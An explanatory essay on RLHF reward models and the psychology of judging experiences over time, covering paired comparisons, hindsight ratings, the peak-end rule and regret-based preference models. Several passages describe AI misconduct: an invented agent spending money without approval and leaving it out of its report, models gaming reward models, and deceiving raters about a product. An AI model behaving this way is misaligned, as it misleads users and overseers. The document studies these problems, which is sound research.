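# Reward models trained on one-off comparisons and human judgments that unfold over time

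## What preference labels record and what they leave out

A reward model is a machine-learning model that predicts which outputs people prefer and expresses the prediction as a number. Developers use that number to train a second model, usually a chatbot or an agent (a system that acts through software tools over many steps). This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where reinforcement learning means training by trial and reward. It is useful because most people can pick the better of two attempts at a helpful reply or a graceful backflip, even though nobody can write down a formula for either.

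Most labels used to train a reward model come from one person judging one isolated output or short clip at one moment. These labels are cheap to collect and seem to suit short answers. It is less clear that they suit an agent that works for hundreds of steps, or advice whose results appear weeks later. Several groups of researchers now argue that they do not, and the parts of their argument need separate evidence.

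### From a choice to a score

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes the standard method, applied to summarizing Reddit posts. People compare two summaries of the same post and choose the better one. The researchers train a reward model to predict those choices. They then use a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), to adjust the summarizing model so that the reward model gives its summaries higher scores.

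The middle step rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every item a hidden strength and treats each observed choice as a noisy sign of those strengths. If outputs A and B have scores a and b, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

If output A scores 2 and output B scores 1, the chance of preferring A is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of three points gives 95%. Lambert points out in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that only the gap matters. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, so a score of 2 means nothing by itself. The label records only which output was preferred, so both may be bad.

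A chatbot's reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of the text into a single number. During training, the penalty for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeler's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the labeler chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Training shifts the scores until the average penalty over many thousands of pairs stops falling.

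In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues gave their model a customer's prompt, had it write one reply, scored the reply with the reward model and ended the episode there. The algorithm then made high-scoring replies more likely. They also subtracted a penalty from the score when the model drifted from its earlier way of writing, because a model trained hard enough to raise its score learns to write text that the reward model overrates.

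### What the labelers saw

The modern form of the method comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. A trajectory is the full sequence of situations and actions in one run of an agent, and a segment is a short piece of it. Labelers watched two segments as video clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, declared a tie, or marked the pair as impossible to compare. The average answer took three to five seconds. With 700 such answers per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

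The Bradley-Terry formula also applies to clips if each clip's score is its partial return, the sum of the rewards that the model gives to its separate moments. A clip whose moments earn 1, 0 and 1 totals 2, a clip with 0, 1 and 0 totals 1, and the predicted preference for the first is again 73%. Reordering the rewards within a clip doesn't change its score, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the formula in effect treats the labeler as indifferent to when things happen. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, object that partial return ignores where the clip starts and ends. They propose regret instead, which measures how far the decisions in the clip fall short of the best ones.

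The written instructions further limited what labelers could consider. For the robotics tasks, labelers were told to "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip". For the Atari games, they were to disregard how the agent had got into its situation, even if one agent had more lives left or had reached a later level. If the agent was already dead when the clip began, they were to count the clip as average play. The instructions deliberately excluded the past, which makes sense given the formula. The model spreads each label over the moments in the clip, so credit for earlier play would go to the wrong moments.

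Clip length was a compromise to make good use of labelers' time. Christiano and colleagues found that comparing longer clips taught the model more per clip but less per frame, and that single frames did much worse than clips on the robotics tasks. Very short clips wasted effort because labelers needed a while to see what was going on, so the team chose roughly the shortest clip that avoided this problem. On the game Qbert, the agent never got past the first level with human labels, and the team suggests this may be because short clips of that game are confusing. They also cite earlier experiments in which people compared entire trajectories. They gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as those experiments did, using less than ten times the human time.

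For chatbots, labelers compare replies instead of clips. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to rank between four and nine replies to one prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. Labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Early in the project, labelers also marked whether a reply was "potentially harmful". The team dropped that question because it required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the text. Instead, labelers marked features they could check by reading the reply, such as whether it contains violent content or denigrates a protected group.

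In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) collected a choice at every turn of a conversation, typically about four per conversation. The labeler read two replies, picked one and continued the conversation from it. Each label could therefore reflect the conversation so far but not later turns, and the process they describe has no step for changing an earlier choice after a reply turns out badly. Labelers also did little checking when they chose. They often preferred replies with web links that did not work, which they could have discovered by clicking.

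Bai and colleagues found that the reward model's probabilities matched the labelers' choices very well on the helpfulness data. The scores accurately summarize what labelers choose, at least on outputs like those in the training data, but they also leave out whatever the labelers had no chance to see.

Developers have since adopted more kinds of feedback. According to Lambert's *Preference Data*, another chapter of the same textbook, labelers still mostly compare two replies side by side, often rating how strongly they prefer one, and in longer conversations they normally judge only the reply to the final prompt. Ordinary users give replies a thumbs up or down. Language models also do some of the judging, but the leading developers do not publish how much. For mathematics and code, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes training on answers that a program can check, without preference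 labels. For open-ended tasks, developers increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria that a language model acting as judge checks one by one.

Some recent work changes what the judge sees. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, built a test set of paired agent trajectories that run from 2 to 64 turns and include tool calls and tool outputs. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), model judges score single actions, but only after the episode has ended and with the whole trajectory in view. The unit judged there is as small as in 2017, but the context is far larger and includes the outcome.

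### A trip in twenty steps

In an invented example, someone asks an agent to arrange a four-day trip to a conference. The agent reads the calendar, compares flights and, at step eight, buys a non-refundable ticket without asking. It then books a hotel and a transfer. At step twenty, its last, it writes a polished report that gives the itinerary and the total cost but does not mention that the ticket is non-refundable. Three weeks later the organizers move the conference, and the traveler loses the fare.

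"Judgment over time" can mean four things here. The first is that the thing being judged is long. A labeler who reads only the report judges step twenty, and one who sees only steps twelve to fourteen judges a competent hotel booking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the reward as the weight of the good criteria met plus the weight of the bad ones avoided, divided by the total weight. Suppose staying within budget carries 3 points, a clear itinerary 2, and avoiding irrevocable spending without approval 5. A judge who reads only the report finds no fault and gives 10/10, while a judge who reads the full log sees the unapproved spending and gives 5/10. The scores can differ even if no time passes between them, since the log can be read within minutes of the run. Wang and colleagues similarly object that tests of only the final response can miss a fluent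 answer that contradicts what the agent's own tools returned.

The judge's impression also forms over time. A traveler who watches the run live may feel reassured by the calendar check, uneasy at step eight and soothed by the report, and the final verdict depends on how much of each reaction remains. Someone who reads the whole log afterward can go back to step eight and dwell on it. The two may disagree about the same trajectory because one of them had to follow it in order and remember it. Machine judges face a similar limit. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* notes that a judge working during a run can use only the steps so far.

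One-off comparisons also miss consequences that come later. When the report arrives, nothing has gone wrong yet, and even a careful reader can't tell from it that the organizers will move the conference. A rating given at that point is an immediate rating; one given after the fare is lost, or after the rater has seen a simulation of such a loss, is a hindsight rating. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) stress that using hindsight ratings differs from training on longer conversations. A longer conversation extends the period under judgment only to the last message, while they study what users do after closing the chat. Their browser extension asks for a rating after a conversation and again when a related email arrives, such as a booking confirmation.

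Finally, the judge's own standard can change. After a year of smooth bookings, the traveler may no longer mind purchases without approval, and would call the same run fine given the same facts. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) notes that existing methods represent a person's preferences with a single fixed reward function, and considers which preferences a system should serve when they change. This is difficult partly because the system can cause the change. An agent that books smoothly enough leads its owner to stop checking, and the paper argues that common training practices may reward this kind of influence.

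Long interactions and delayed effects do not have to occur together. The effects of a one-line answer about a medicine may take months, while the last move of a long chess game settles the result. The distinction matters most when someone rates the same run twice and the ratings differ. A traveler rating a twenty-step run for the second time may have lost the fare, forgotten most of the steps, or come to care about different things, and the two ratings alone don't show which of these happened. Gebreegziabher and colleagues' tool records both ratings and leaves open which one is correct.

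### The argument against snapshot labels

Gebreegziabher and colleagues call current alignment methods "shallow in time". *Position* (2026), which argues that language models should serve their users' long-term well-being, similarly objects that short-horizon preference signals favor whatever pleases in the next turn. The argument has four premises.

1. Judgments of the parts do not fix the judgment of the whole. Someone could approve nineteen of the twenty steps and still reject the trip, or approve every clip and dislike the run. The standard formula assumes that a clip's value is the sum of its moments, and training then pursues the sum over the entire run. The premise denies that such sums reproduce what people think of complete trajectories. It is a claim about human judgment as much as about mathematics, and it could be true of some tasks and false of others.

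2. An early label cannot register late effects. Taken strictly this needs a qualification, because a rater can guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, treat an immediate rating as containing a forecast: it reflects the value the person expects, given what the person believes after the interaction. The traveler who rates the report highly is betting that the plans will hold. So the premise comes to this: an early label registers late effects only as well as the rater predicts them. How much that loses depends on how good the predictions are.

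3. Training against the label widens the gap. A label that is wrong at random might do little harm, but training searches for outputs that score well, and it may find those where the score and the real value part ways. Liang and colleagues describe a specific route. If the rating depends on a forecast, a model can raise the rating by making the forecast rosier, for instance by telling a shopper that a television has a feature it lacks. This goes beyond the familiar finding that models exploit a reward model's errors. Bai and colleagues split their data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a chatbot against one of them; after about 150,000 training samples the two reward models began to disagree about its progress. Both halves held the same kind of snapshot label, so that result bears on errors of fit and leaves the question of time untouched. The usual remedy is also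 different. Christiano and colleagues found that labels gathered only at the start of training could produce a Pong player that avoided losing points and never tried to score, and they kept collecting fresh labels as the agent changed. Fresh clips expose a fault that a labeler can see in a clip. They would not expose the unrefundable ticket.

4. Another unit or another time of asking would do better. This is the practical conclusion people want to draw, and it does not follow from the other three. The alternatives include labels on whole trajectories, labels on each step with the full run in view, and ratings after the outcome, and each has its own costs. Wang and colleagues report that the accuracy of automatic judges falls sharply on long trajectories. Later ratings are harder to get: in the trial by Gebreegziabher and colleagues, only 71 of 182 conversations received both a first and a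 follow-up rating. A late rating can also blame an agent for bad luck, as when the organizers move a conference nobody expected them to move. The fair test sets a snapshot label against its replacement at the same expense, and asks which one trains the agent people would rather have.

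## How people judge a sequence of events

The claim that judgments of the parts do not determine the judgment of the whole is partly psychological, and psychologists have tested it since the early 1990s, mostly by studying pain and pleasure. In a typical experiment, people report how they feel from moment to moment, then judge the episode as a whole. The researchers look for the rule that best predicts the overall judgment from the earlier reports.

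The obvious way to judge a sequence of events is to add up how good or bad each moment is. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, explain the appeal of this method with a course of painful injections. Anyone who agrees that nine injections are worse than seven by exactly the pain of the eighth and ninth accepts that suffering adds up. Partial return, the score that the standard formula gives to a clip, is the same kind of sum. Adding up implies temporal monotonicity: an extra moment of pain at the end of an episode must make it worse, and an extra moment of pleasure must make it better.

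### Cold water, film clips and colonoscopies

People break this principle when they choose between real pains. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 male students put a hand in cold water twice. In the short trial, the student held one hand in moderately painful 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for 30 more seconds while the experimenters warmed the water by about one degree without telling him. Some students did the short trial first and others the long one. During both, they turned a dial to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14. They then chose which trial to repeat, believing they would have to go through with it.

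Twenty-two of the 32 students chose the long trial, even though it contained all the pain of the short one plus another half minute. The dial readings suggest that they chose it because the discomfort eased at the end. After 60 seconds, discomfort was nearly the same in both trials (8.44 and 8.34), but in the long trial it then fell by an average of 2.65 points as the water warmed. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11 hardly noticed the warming, and six of them chose the short trial. In a repeat of the experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

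Most of the students knew which trial had lasted longer, but they made little use of this when choosing. Their choices had a correlation of 0.80 with their memory of overall discomfort and only 0.16 with their judgment of duration.

Fredrickson and Kahneman found a similar pattern with films. Thirty-two students watched short clips without a plot, some pleasant (penguins diving off a glacier) and some horrible (an amputation). They moved a slider to show how they felt during each clip, then rated their overall pleasure or discomfort when it ended. Each clip came in two versions, one about three times as long as the other. The researchers compared the overall rating with the peak (the most extreme slider reading) and the end (the average reading over the last ten seconds). For pleasant clips, peak and end together correlated 0.78 with the overall rating, while the length of the clip correlated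 only 0.13. For unpleasant clips, the figures were 0.69 and 0.25. Viewers rated the longer unpleasant clips as worse, but they had also felt worse as those clips went on. Length made no difference once the researchers held peak and end constant.

Two terms came from these results. The peak-end rule holds that people judge a past episode by roughly the average of how they felt at its most intense moment and at its last moment. Duration neglect means that the length of an episode has little or no effect on their judgment beyond its effect on how they feel at particular moments.

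For an ending to shape how people judge the whole experience, they also have to see it as an ending. Fredrickson and Kahneman describe an earlier experiment in which pairs of strangers talked for three half-hour sessions. People's feelings during the last session closely matched their opinion of the whole relationship if they thought the acquaintance was over, but not if they expected to meet again.

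In *Patients' Memories of Painful Medical Treatments*, Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) recorded patients' pain during 154 colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible camera, and 133 lithotripsies, which break up stones in the body with shock waves. Patients' later judgments of their total pain correlated with their pain at the worst moment and during the last three minutes. They did not remember long procedures as especially bad, even though the colonoscopies lasted from 4 to 69 minutes, according to Kahneman and colleagues.

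Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, then tried to apply the finding. For about half of 682 patients, chosen at random, doctors let the tip of the camera rest in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This was uncomfortable but hurt less than what came before. These patients reported less pain in the final minutes (1.7 against 2.5 out of 10) and rated the whole examination as somewhat less unpleasant (4.4 against 4.9). The researchers hoped that milder memories would bring more people back for their next examination. Over about five years, 53% returned, compared with 48% of the other patients. This difference could easily be chance, and it became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for earlier colonoscopies, the reason for the examination and what the doctors had found.

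### Peak and end against the plain average

The cold-water result counts against a simple sum, but it doesn't show that people use the peak and the end. Kahneman and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that makes the problem easy to see. People read a series of discomfort ratings, supposedly made every five minutes by someone going through an unpleasant experience. They judged the series 2-5-8-4 to be much less bad than 2-5-8, although it contains the same discomfort and five minutes more. Three simple rules give these scores, where a higher number is worse:

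| Rule | 2-5-8 | 2-5-8-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 15 | 19 |
| Plain average | 5 | 4.75 |
| Average of peak and end | 8 | 6 |

The sum ranks the episodes in the wrong order. Both averages rank them correctly because a mild final moment lowers the plain average as well as the average of peak and end. To choose between the averages, researchers have to test which one better predicts people's verdicts across many different episodes.

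*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results of this kind. Peak and end correlated 0.581 with the overall verdict, which means they account for about a third of the variation in verdicts. They predicted the verdict better than the first moment, the least intense moment, or the trend over the episode, but only about as well as the plain average of all the moments. Duration had almost no effect. The analysis strongly supports duration neglect, but it doesn't settle whether people rely on the peak and end in particular.

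The two rules are hard to separate because an episode with a terrible worst moment usually has a bad average too. In the 2003 colonoscopy trial, patients' later ratings correlated 0.56 with average pain, 0.44 with peak pain and 0.33 with final pain. In *Mental effort and discomfort* (Hsu, Propp and colleagues, 2018), 401 students added numbers on a screen for five to nine rounds and rated their discomfort after each round. Their later ratings of total discomfort correlated 0.84 with the peak and 0.86 with the average, but had almost no correlation with the number of rounds (−0.03).

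For richer experiences, the average tends to predict people's overall ratings better than the peak and end do. Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues (2019), in *From Experience to Memory*, showed 40 students a virtual-reality film and found that the average of their feelings across its episodes was the better predictor. The sample was small, and the students rated the episodes after the film, so those ratings also came from memory. Lim, Yoon and colleagues (2020), in *Retrospective Evaluation of Sequential Events and the Influence of Preference-Dependent Working Memory*, had 66 men rate photographs one at a time and later rate short sequences of them. The average again predicted best, although peak and end had some predictive power.

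People seem to judge ordinary days in much the same way. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2009 study by Talya Miron-Shatz as one case where the peak-end rule fails. In that study, people in three national samples reconstructed the previous day episode by episode. The average feeling, weighted by how long each episode lasted, best predicted how they rated the day. They largely ignored how the day ended, and peaks mattered mainly when they compared the day with other days.

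Larger samples can detect smaller effects. In *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025) collected 131,575 reports of momentary well-being from 1,889 people, who answered several times a day for about four weeks. The best, worst and latest experiences influenced people's later summaries more than they would have if people had averaged all their experiences. The size of this effect depended on the wording of the final question and on whether a "peak" meant a moment, a day or a week. An especially good or bad week had more influence than an especially good or bad moment.

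The peak-end rule can also fail outright. An earlier experiment had found, as the rule predicts, that children at Halloween were happier with a chocolate bar alone than with a chocolate bar followed by bubblegum. Mah and Bernstein (2019), in *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults*, ran three experiments on small gifts with 988 people aged 2 to 97. In one of them, people rated their happiness at 5.72 out of 7 after a chocolate bar, 4.53 after a lollipop, and 5.76 after the bar followed by the lollipop. The peak-end rule fails here because the weaker ending didn't lower the rating. A plain average also fails, since it would put the pair at about 5.1, and so does a sum, since the lollipop added almost nothing. People seem to have rated the pair by the sweet they liked more. However, receiving two sweets within a few seconds is hardly an extended experience,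 and nobody had to remember anything before giving a rating.

The peak-end rule appears to wear off with time. Li and colleagues cite a study of vacations in which peak and end predicted people's evaluations up to three weeks later, but not after seven weeks. By then people seemed to draw more on their general idea of the trip than on particular moments. Fredrickson and Kahneman found a hint of this within an hour. They had 96 new participants rank the clips at the end of a session. Half knew about the ranking while they watched, and the other half learned of it only afterward and had to rely on memory. The second group ranked a film of a puppy playing with a flower higher than the first group did, and a film of waves lower. The researchers suspect that people working from memory were ranking the idea of each film, and the idea of a puppy is more appealing than the idea of waves.

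### Updating a belief item by item

Someone who reads an agent's log is usually not in pain. They are collecting evidence about whether the agent did its job, and a different line of research covers that. Its best-known theory is the belief-adjustment model, which Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn set out in full in 1992. The model describes how a person revises a belief as evidence arrives one piece at a time:

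new belief = old belief + weight × (strength of the evidence − reference point)

A person judging whether an agent did good work holds a belief between 0 (certainly not) and 1 (certainly). Their current belief is called the anchor. They read the next item and rate it from −1 to +1 by how strongly it counts against or for the belief. They compare this rating with a reference point, which is zero if they only ask whether the item is good or bad news, and then move their belief up or down.

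The size of the move depends on the anchor. For bad news the weight equals the current belief, and for good news it equals 1 minus the current belief. The full model also multiplies these weights by a person's sensitivity to bad and good news, which the examples here set to 1. The same bad news therefore lowers a high opinion more than a low one. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues describe this prediction in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*.

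This makes order matter. Suppose a labeler starts at 0.5 and reads one good item and one bad item, each with a strength of 0.6. If the good one comes first, the belief rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. The bad item then lowers it to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.32. In the other order, the belief first falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.68.

| Order | Start | After the first item | After the second item |
|---|---|---|---|
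| Good, then bad | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| Bad, then good | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.68 |

The labeler sees the same evidence both times but ends up on opposite sides of the midpoint. The later item has more influence each time, which psychologists call a recency effect. In this version of the model, the final beliefs under the two orders differ by the product of the two strengths, whatever the starting belief. The difference here is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, but it would be only 0.04 with two weak items of strength 0.2.

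When all the evidence points the same way, order has no effect. Two good items with strengths of 0.6 and 0.3 remove 60% and 30% of the remaining doubt, so doubt falls from 0.5 to 0.14 in either order. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, identify the model's main prediction for financial decisions as strong recency when the evidence conflicts and no order effect when it agrees.

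The experiments in *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) support the part of the model about conflicting evidence. They found recency when items disagreed, and more of it when the items lay further apart in value, as the product of the strengths would suggest. Training meant to help participants understand the task did not remove the effect. Others have applied the model to people who weigh evidence for a living. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) treats an audit as a sequence in which the auditor keeps revising a belief about whether a company's statement is true.

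People also judge evidence against a reference point. *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* describes a variant in which people expect evidence to reach some minimum strength, and favorable evidence weaker than that lowers their belief. A labeler who expects an agent to show that it checked the refund terms may mark it down for a vague assurance, even though the assurance is weak evidence in its favor.

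A grader might also keep a running score, use it as the reference point for each new step, and move it part of the way toward that step's quality. Starting from 0.5, a step worth 0.9 followed by a step worth 0.1 leaves the score at 0.28, while the reverse order leaves it at 0.72. In the model's terms, this way of reading evidence is estimation, and the for-or-against way is evaluation. *Adaptation to recent outcomes attenuates the lasting effect of initial experience* studies a game of inflating balloons and suggests that players may have used both.

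All of these examples assume that people revise their belief after every item. Someone who gives a single judgment at the end may combine the items first. In the example with two items of equal strength, the good and the bad then cancel out, and the belief stays at 0.5 in either order. Hogarth and Einhorn still expected order to matter in practice. With a few simple items, they expected the earliest to count for more, because it forms the impression that later items adjust. With complicated material, they expected people to update as they read, even if nobody asked them to, because keeping everything in mind is too hard. Later items would then count for more again. In a long series, they expected people to become less responsive to new items, which favors the beginning.

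Labeling schemes differ in the same way. Bai and colleagues' labelers made a choice at every turn of a conversation, while someone who grades a finished run gives one answer at the end. In the trip example, the unapproved ticket comes at step eight and the polished report at step twenty. A labeler who updates while reading would judge the agent too favorably, because the report comes last. But a log of several hundred steps is both complicated and long, and the model makes opposite predictions for those two properties. It therefore doesn't settle which end of such a log a labeler would overweight, although researchers have reported recency in ratings of search sessions and dialogues.

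### Improving sequences and side-by-side choices

People also care whether things are getting better or worse. George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed this in 1993 with questions about dinner. Among people who preferred a fancy French restaurant to a local Greek one, 80% wanted the French dinner in one month rather than in two. When they could have both dinners, one in each month, 57% put the Greek dinner first.

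A formula that adds up separate moments and gives later ones less weight can't explain why the same person would want a French dinner sooner rather than later, yet save the better restaurant for last when planning two dinners. Under that formula, if an earlier French dinner is worth more than a later one, the better restaurant should come first in the pair too. Being asked about both dinners seems to make people think of them as a sequence, and they like sequences that improve. This is a problem for reinforcement learning, which usually maximizes a sum of rewards, often with later rewards discounted.

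The sequences people say they want in advance may differ from the ones they rate highly afterward. Lim and colleagues note that their laboratory had asked the same participants what order they would like to see pictures in, and the answers did not correlate with their ratings of sequences they had already seen. In Alaybek and colleagues' analysis, trend also predicted ratings less well than peak and end did. There is some evidence that people prefer improvement in retrospect, though. Lim and colleagues cite a study of meals that found no peak-end effect but found that people preferred meals whose dishes got better.

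Seeing an alternative can also change a person's judgment. In 1996 Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay for secondhand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. When people saw both, which psychologists call joint evaluation, they offered $27 for the larger dictionary and $19 for the smaller. When each person saw only one, which is called separate evaluation, they offered $20 for the larger and $24 for the smaller.

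Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to judge alone. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect. Seeing the two books side by side lets people judge the number of entries. Hsee found a similar reversal when people set salaries for two job candidates, one who had written many programs in the required computer language and one who had written few but had much better grades. People offered the experienced candidate more when they compared the two directly, but offered the candidate with better grades more when they judged each candidate alone.

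Most preference labels come from joint evaluation, while most users see a single reply. The reward model may therefore learn to value features that labelers notice only in a comparison. Suppose one travel agent's report compares forty flights and another's compares six. A labeler who sees both reports will easily notice the difference. A traveler who sees only the second can't tell whether six is few, but will immediately notice a misspelled hotel name.

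The dictionary with twice as many entries probably is more useful, and the direct comparison helped people see it, so this effect doesn't make pairwise labels worse. But a comparison can also make a trivial difference look important. Hsee's work implies that a pairwise choice and a rating of a single output can disagree without either person being careless, so a developer can't assume that the reply that wins a comparison is the one a user would rate highest when seeing each reply alone.

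### From felt experience to assessed performance

The best-known findings are mostly about feelings. The students with their hands in cold water, the colonoscopy patients, the film viewers and the people who described their well-being by phone or email all reported on their own experience. In the belief-adjustment experiments and Hsee's hiring question, people assessed something outside themselves. Labeling an agent is much closer to the second kind of task, so we can't assume the peak-end rule applies to it.

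The pattern also appears when people judge pain they didn't feel. Among people who only read the series 2-5-8-4, peak and end together accounted for 94% of the variation in judgments. Doctors and nurses who watched the colonoscopies also judged patients' pain by its worst and last moments and ignored its length. But these observers were judging how bad an experience had been for somebody, not whether the doctor had done a good job.

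Li and colleagues surveyed 324 patients at a hospital in Xinjiang, a median of four minutes after their consultation, about the visit and how far they trusted the doctor. Trust correlated slightly more strongly with ratings of the end of the visit (0.861) than with ratings of the process (0.839) or the high points (0.830). But all the answers came from one questionnaire, and a patient who liked the doctor probably rated everything highly. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this effect limits what such correlations can show. They also argue that the general mechanism of selective memory may carry over from pain to appraisals, but that the specific finding about pain does not do so by itself.

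A habit that counts as an error in remembering pain may be reasonable in grading work. The end of a task often contains the result, so it should get extra weight. An agent that breaks a program and then repairs it has done better than one that does the same things in the opposite order. A single terrible step, such as deleting a user's files, can also outweigh many good ones. Neglecting duration is harder to defend, because extra steps take time and money, and a labeler who ignores them will fail to penalize waste.

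The difference between a sum and an average can also affect training. Both rules always rank two clips of equal length the same way, so labels on such clips can't show which rule people follow. But complete runs differ in length, so the two rules can disagree about them. Twenty moments worth 0.5 each add up to 10, while ten moments worth 0.8 each add up to 8, although the shorter run has the higher average. If people grade work by something like an average, a reward model that adds up moments could favor an agent that prolongs its runs. The studies of pain and films make it plausible that people grade agents this way, but they don't establish it.

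### The momentary and the remembered judgment

When people judge an experience differently in the moment than in memory, someone who trains a system on human judgments has to decide which judgment to use. Kahneman and colleagues call the preference for the longer cold-water trial a mistake. They doubt that a student who had just finished the first 60 seconds would turn down a dry towel to keep a hand in slowly warming water. In their view, the students trusted a misleading memory. But they acknowledge that people who have tried both options are usually the best authority on which is better, and most of these students chose the longer one.

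Philosophers have discussed the medical version of the problem. Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, asks whether doctors should prolong a painful procedure if the patient will then judge the whole episode less bad. Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, argues that the experiments pose no serious ethical dilemma. Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, accepts that a milder memory could benefit patients by leading them to return for useful examinations, but objects to how doctors would have to achieve it. Proper consent would require telling patients about the extra discomfort, which might spoil the effect. Armitage's case for the benefit relies on the 2003 trial having raised return rates, but the trial's unadjusted figures do not show that it did.

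A similar objection about consent applies to training. If users rate an agent only at the end, training can reward it for a pleasant ending, the equivalent of the thirty seconds of warmer water. A cheerful summary after a careless run takes little effort and may raise the rating without helping the user. The user hasn't agreed to this and probably wouldn't.

Momentary ratings are not always the better guide. Nothing a patient learns later can change how much the third minute of a colonoscopy hurt, but later information can correct a judgment of performance. The traveler who feels uneasy when the agent buys a ticket at step eight may find out at step twelve that the airline refunds it in full. The unease was reasonable but mistaken about the purchase. Later information can also mislead, because people tend to blame a decision more once they know it turned out badly, even if it was sensible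 at the time.

For an agent, the better judgment takes proper account of the relevant steps, which both momentary and remembered judgments can fail to do. Some of these failures look fixable. Kahneman and colleagues stress that their students remembered which trial was longer but didn't use what they knew. Fredrickson and Kahneman suggest that drawing attention to duration might keep people from neglecting it, and that people give richer accounts of an episode when researchers show them cues from particular moments. Lim and colleagues cite one study in which the peak-end effect disappeared when people saw the sequence without distractions, and another in which it appeared with numbers but not with a graph of the same kind of information. Someone grading an agent can consult the log, whereas the students had no such record of their trials. Whether graders go back to step eight before giving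 a score probably depends a good deal on how the labeling task presents the log and what it asks them to check.

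## What comparing two short clips can reveal

A labeler who compares two clips usually doesn't see how each run began or ended. This doesn't matter under the standard formula, which scores a clip only by its partial return. But if people judge clips by regret, as Knox and colleagues propose, their labels also reflect the state the agent is in when the clip ends. Labels on short clips then carry some information about the future, which developers misinterpret when they fit the standard formula to those labels.

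### Two ways to score a clip

Both accounts describe an agent that moves through a series of states. In state s it takes an action a, earns a reward r and arrives in the next state. A clip of n steps begins in state s₀ and ends in state sₙ. Its partial return is

partial return = r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁

where r₀ is the reward for the first step in the clip and rₙ₋₁ the reward for the last.

Regret requires two more quantities. V(s) is the total reward that an ideal agent could expect to collect from state s until the end of the task. Q(s, a) is the total it could expect if it took action a first and acted ideally afterward. If a is the best action available, the two are equal. If it is a worse one, Q is smaller, and the shortfall is the regret of that step. The regret of a clip is the sum of these shortfalls:

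regret = [V(s₀) − Q(s₀, a₀)] + … + [V(sₙ₋₁) − Q(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁)]

The predicted choice then follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with lower regret being better:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret of B − regret of A)))

When every action has a certain result, the values of the states in the middle of the clip cancel out, which leaves

regret = V(s₀) − (partial return + V(sₙ))

So regret contains partial return, but it also counts the value of the starting position and the final one.

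Suppose a van loses 1 point per move and is five moves from its goal, so V is −5. In one clip it drives two squares toward the goal, and in another it drives two squares away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the standard formula predicts an even split. The first clip ends three moves from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven moves from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret formula predicts that 98% of choices will favor the first clip.

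Knox and colleagues also give an example with two cars. One clip shows a car speeding toward a brick wall and ends just before the crash. In the other, a car about to hit the wall escapes with a scrape. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scrape has a reward of −1 and a crash has a reward of −100. The speeding car hasn't crashed yet, so its partial return is 0, while the scraped car's is −1. The standard formula therefore predicts that 73% of choices will favor the speeding car. But the speeding car's regret is 100, because it started in safety and ends where it can no longer avoid the crash. The scraped car's regret is 0, because even an ideal driver in that position would have scraped the wall.

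Someone who saw only step eight of the conference trip could object to the non-refundable ticket for the same reason. The purchase has left the traveler in a worse position, even though nothing has gone wrong yet.

### Different goals, identical labels

Knox and colleagues also ask which account would be more useful if labelers followed it exactly. They imagine labelers comparing every pair of clips of a given length infinitely many times. An account is identifiable if every reward function that best fits those labels makes the same behavior optimal as the true reward function.

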